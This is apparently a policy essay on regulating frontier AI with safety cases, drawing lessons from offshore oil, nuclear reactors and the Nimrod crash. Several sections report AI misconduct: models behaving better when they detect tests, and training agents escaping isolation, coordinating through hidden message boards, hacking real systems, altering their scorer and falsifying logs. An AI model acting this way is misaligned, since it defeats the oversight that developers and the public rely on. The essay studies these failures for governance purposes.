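A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. OpenAI tells staff in its training guidelines to track this behaviour, which it calls "metagaming", according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on a Chinese financial news site. Suppose Heron could recognise 900 of the 1,000 tests and behaved well in all of them. The testers would not know which 100 tests it had failed to recognise. Only those 100 would show how it behaves in real use, so the limit would rise from 0.3% to 3%.

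These limits apply equally to a pass mark in a statute and to a retest by officials. A statute could require a failure rate below one in a billion, but nobody could check that a model met it.

### Oil platforms

Other industries face disasters too rare to measure by testing. Several of them use safety cases, in which a company argues that its system is safe based on its design, how staff operate it, and test results. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to these industries and examine how well AI developers have adapted it.

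Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. A day crew had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night crew started the pump without knowing this. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that such inspections were too superficial to test how well the operator managed safety.

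Cullen's 1990 report recommended that every operator write a safety case. It also led to the job of checking safety moving from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Under regulations from 1992, operators have had to identify what could cause a major accident, show that they have reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable, and get the regulator to accept their case. This system combines a written principle with expert review and the power to reject a case.

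The United States relied more on detailed rules. Federal inspectors checked offshore equipment against a list of possible violations, and their agency also collected the government's oil revenue. On 20 April 2010, a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. Managers were visiting that day partly to celebrate the rig's seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. The crew had misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. Federal rules did not require that test or specify how to interpret it.

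A presidential commission later compared death rates. From 2004 to 2009, the offshore industry had over four times as many deaths per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. This is the best figure in favour of the British approach, but it's far from proof:

- Countries may count deaths differently, and their platforms, weather and workforces differ.
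- The European figure also reflects Norway's waters, where regulators oversee operators' safety management but do not use British-style safety cases.
- Most offshore deaths come from ordinary accidents, such as falls and dropped loads, so a low death rate does not show that blowouts are unlikely.

The Montara well off Australia blew out in 2009, when Australia already required safety cases for offshore platforms. Different officials were responsible for approving the well, so the blowout was not a clean test of safety cases. But it shows the danger of leaving the most hazardous part of an operation outside the review.

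### Nuclear reactors

Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI thinks governments should regulate AI like nuclear power, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Britain's Generic Design Assessment gives an idea of how long that could take.

In the UK's Generic Design Assessment, nuclear and environmental regulators examine a reactor design before anyone builds it there. They start with the designer's general safety claims and examine the detailed evidence in later steps. The designer pays for their time. The assessment doesn't grant a licence, but nobody can operate a reactor without a licence, so the designer has good reason to satisfy the regulators.

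| Reactor design | Assessment began | Regulators accepted the design | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | 2007 | December 2012 | 5 years |
| AP1000 | 2007 | March 2017 | Nearly 10 years, including a long pause by the company |
| UK ABWR | 2013 | December 2017 | Nearly 5 years |
| UK HPR1000 | January 2017 | February 2022 | 5 years |

The review of the EPR nuclear reactor had much in common with iterative review of AI. Regulators objected that the reactor's computerised control and safety systems were not independent enough of each other, and the designers added a backup that did not use computers. In December 2011 the regulators gave the design interim acceptance with 31 unresolved issues, which the company needed another year to resolve.

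British nuclear regulators also have written numerical targets. The yearly risk of an accident at a site that would kill 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000, and the longer-term objective is 1 in 10 million. Nobody can test a reactor for 10 million years, so engineers estimate the risk from how likely its parts are to fail. If each of three backup pumps has a 1% chance of failing when needed, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million, provided the failures are independent. The regulators then ask what could disable all three at once, such as a flood.

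AI developers can't yet do this calculation. Northgate can list Heron's safeguards, but it has no reliable failure rates for them, and one clever request might defeat several at once. An AI safety case therefore has to rely much more on judgement than a nuclear one does.

The other obstacle is time, because a five-year review of each frontier model would last through many later generations of models. Governments could adopt the nuclear timetable only if they were willing to slow development drastically. The nuclear assessment also has no safety record yet, because Britain has not switched on a reactor that went through it.

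### How a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence with QinetiQ as the independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have exposed the flaw that probably caused the fire, because leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe. He called the work "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified. The people involved assumed the aircraft must be safe after 30 years of service, so they used the safety case to document what they already believed.

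That is the same mistake as relying too heavily on a run of clean tests. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, and he wanted people who knew the equipment to do more of the work. He also recommended calling them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none.

AI developers are even more tempted to write a reassuring document, because a model can earn a lot of money from the day the company finishes it. A regulator could ask for evidence that the case changed something, such as a safeguard, a test or a launch date. If Northgate wrote 300 pages about Heron and changed nothing as a result, officials should suspect that its engineers decided to release the model first and wrote the argument afterwards.

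### A model that nobody planned to release

Some dangers appear before a company considers releasing a model. From May to July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model intended only for internal use.

Many of the agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another, but they found ways to get both. They left messages for one another and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. A main cause was that they were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents had no safe way to give up.

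The table combines OpenAI's timeline with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders of the later security response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff decided the test could continue |
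| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team opened an incident, rebuilt the service and let tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regained internet access | The tests continued |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led to an investigation | Staff began stopping the tests, then told Hugging Face and the public |

A review before release would not have helped, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model. The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 ends when a developer gives its model to trusted partners, so a model that stayed inside OpenAI would not have come up for review.

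California's law looks better as written, since a large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use. But it's uncertain whether OpenAI would have had to report this incident. Nobody died or was injured, so the most relevant condition would be a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN panel's finding that agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs, and that conduct might qualify. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in July, would require reports of some loss-of-control events, but only outside "structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Legislators probably meant to avoid discouraging realistic tests, but the exemption could cover incidents like this one.

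Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were also affected. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Meta has acknowledged that one of its models hacked real systems during testing.

Officials may learn little about how a model behaves inside the company by testing it with the safeguards customers get. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Officials who tested only that version would have seen a much safer system than the one OpenAI's researchers were using.

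Axios reported in November that both OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. If release review becomes stricter, companies may keep more models for internal use. The public would be safer from misuse by customers, but officials would see less of the most dangerous systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to carry out "pre-deployment evaluations". These would have covered the July incident only if "deployment" included a company's own use and tests of its models.

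### Reviewing a model before it is finished

Belfield's staged plan includes a review before training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise proposes using safety cases for decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it. But Belfield points out that people often learn what a system can do only after training it. Reviewers can't judge Heron's abilities before training, but they can ask whether Northgate could still contain Heron if it turned out much more capable than expected.

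Whether a model poses a catastrophic risk may change during training, so one review at the start isn't enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training a model to behave well is reliable enough yet. When staff start using the model for ordinary work, it may gain access to the internet, their messages and the company's source code. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company regards this shift as a major change in risk. Government reviewers might therefore learn more by reviewing a model before internal deployment than before public release.

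Internal use can also reveal what tests miss. In a separate case in July 2026, OpenAI paused a model built for long tasks after limited use by staff exposed new kinds of failure (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The company used the failures to design new tests. According to Tarre (*OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, 2026), staff then regained limited access. This case is a good argument for introducing models gradually and monitoring them closely, but that approach works only if the first failures are small.

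OpenAI also wants to require safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. As 卜 describes the guidelines:

- The safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave well, how it isolates the model and how it monitors it.
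- A different member of the team writes a report arguing against the case, and the training team has to respond.
- The senior research, safety and science leaders who review the case can each veto the run.
- If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.
- Auditors get enough access to check the argument.

The dissenting report is a sensible answer to the Nimrod problem, because somebody has the job of looking for what is wrong. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI and probably know how much a delay would cost. The guidelines are also voluntary, so the company can relax them. A law could require the same procedure from every large developer and give an outsider one of the vetoes.

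If such a review is triggered only by the highest danger rating, it can miss a model that is already dangerous enough to break into another company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "Critical" capabilities, the highest rating, must have strong safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, describes Astra as the first model to receive that rating, and the research model behind most of the July incident had not received it. Reviewing every large training run would avoid this problem, but many of the runs examined would turn out to be harmless.

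### Who can say stop

OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but somebody has to give that order. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network settings. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. Under a limit the company had set in August, responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity after 30 minutes unless they can show that the alarm is false.

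Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, the ability to stop a system, from institutional control, which requires someone with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. On 27 June OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but judged that they didn't need to, so a faster way to stop it would not have changed their decision.

Their paper proposes a supervisor inside each frontier developer, with an employee's access and independent funding. The supervisor could stop the developer from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting autonomous agents work outside an isolated environment. Whoever holds this power would not report to the chief executive. A concern would go to a senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. A developer could begin by signing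 a contract, but they expect the arrangement would eventually need a law.

Companies can reasonably object that a supervisor could stop valuable work over a false alarm. Suppose a three-day pause costs Northgate $30 million and, if the alarm is real, would prevent a $10 billion disaster. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a real alarm is more than 0.3%. At that rate, over 99% of pauses would be unnecessary, and each would infuriate the company that paid for it. A supervisor would need legal protection from dismissal for good-faith mistakes, and the company would need a quick appeal so that a three-day pause did not last three months.

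Regulatory powers offer little protection if nobody dares to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 even though the Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years and had broad powers over it. They suggest testing the power to stop under independent observation, much like a fire drill.

They also want developers to publish how long each model takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. If checking regularly takes longer than building, unresolved questions about one model will carry over into the next, a backlog they call "review debt". A rule fixed in advance could bar a company from starting its next large training run until the supervisor had settled certain questions about the last one. Comparing build and review times would not, however, show whether a model is safe.

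### Which parts each approach can handle

Fixed rules are best for decisions that must be made quickly. In an emergency, staff shouldn't have to debate whether unauthorised internet access is serious. A law can require developers to isolate models in training, keep records that the models can't alter, pause after certain alerts, and report escapes even when they happen during a test. These duties don't depend on predicting what a model will be able to do, so they should stay useful for longer than a list of forbidden requests.

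Expert reviewers have to judge whether the precautions work. A rule can require isolation, but OpenAI had isolated its agents and they still got out. Officials or evaluators embedded in the company could try to break through the barriers, question the safety case and compare it with what they see inside the company. They need to start before training and stay while the company uses the model internally, and someone independent of the company has to be able to act on what they find.

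| Danger | What fixed rules can do | What iterative review can do |
|---|---|---|
| A company skips a known precaution | Make the precaution compulsory and punish each breach | Notice the omission before it causes harm |
| A model has a flaw that nobody predicted | Very little, beyond a general duty to look for flaws | Find some of them, with no way of knowing how many remain |
| A model escapes during training | Require isolation, monitoring and an automatic pause | Test whether the barriers hold |
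| A safeguard fails once in a million uses | State a limit that nobody can verify | Look for weaknesses, but not measure a rate that low |
| A developer trains a model in secret | Make it illegal | Nothing until somebody finds the developer |

When a failure is too rare to measure, officials under either approach must either accept a risk that nobody can reliably quantify or refuse to let the company build the model. When the possible harm is irreversible, the developer should have to show why its precautions are good enough, and officials need the power to refuse permission if it can't.
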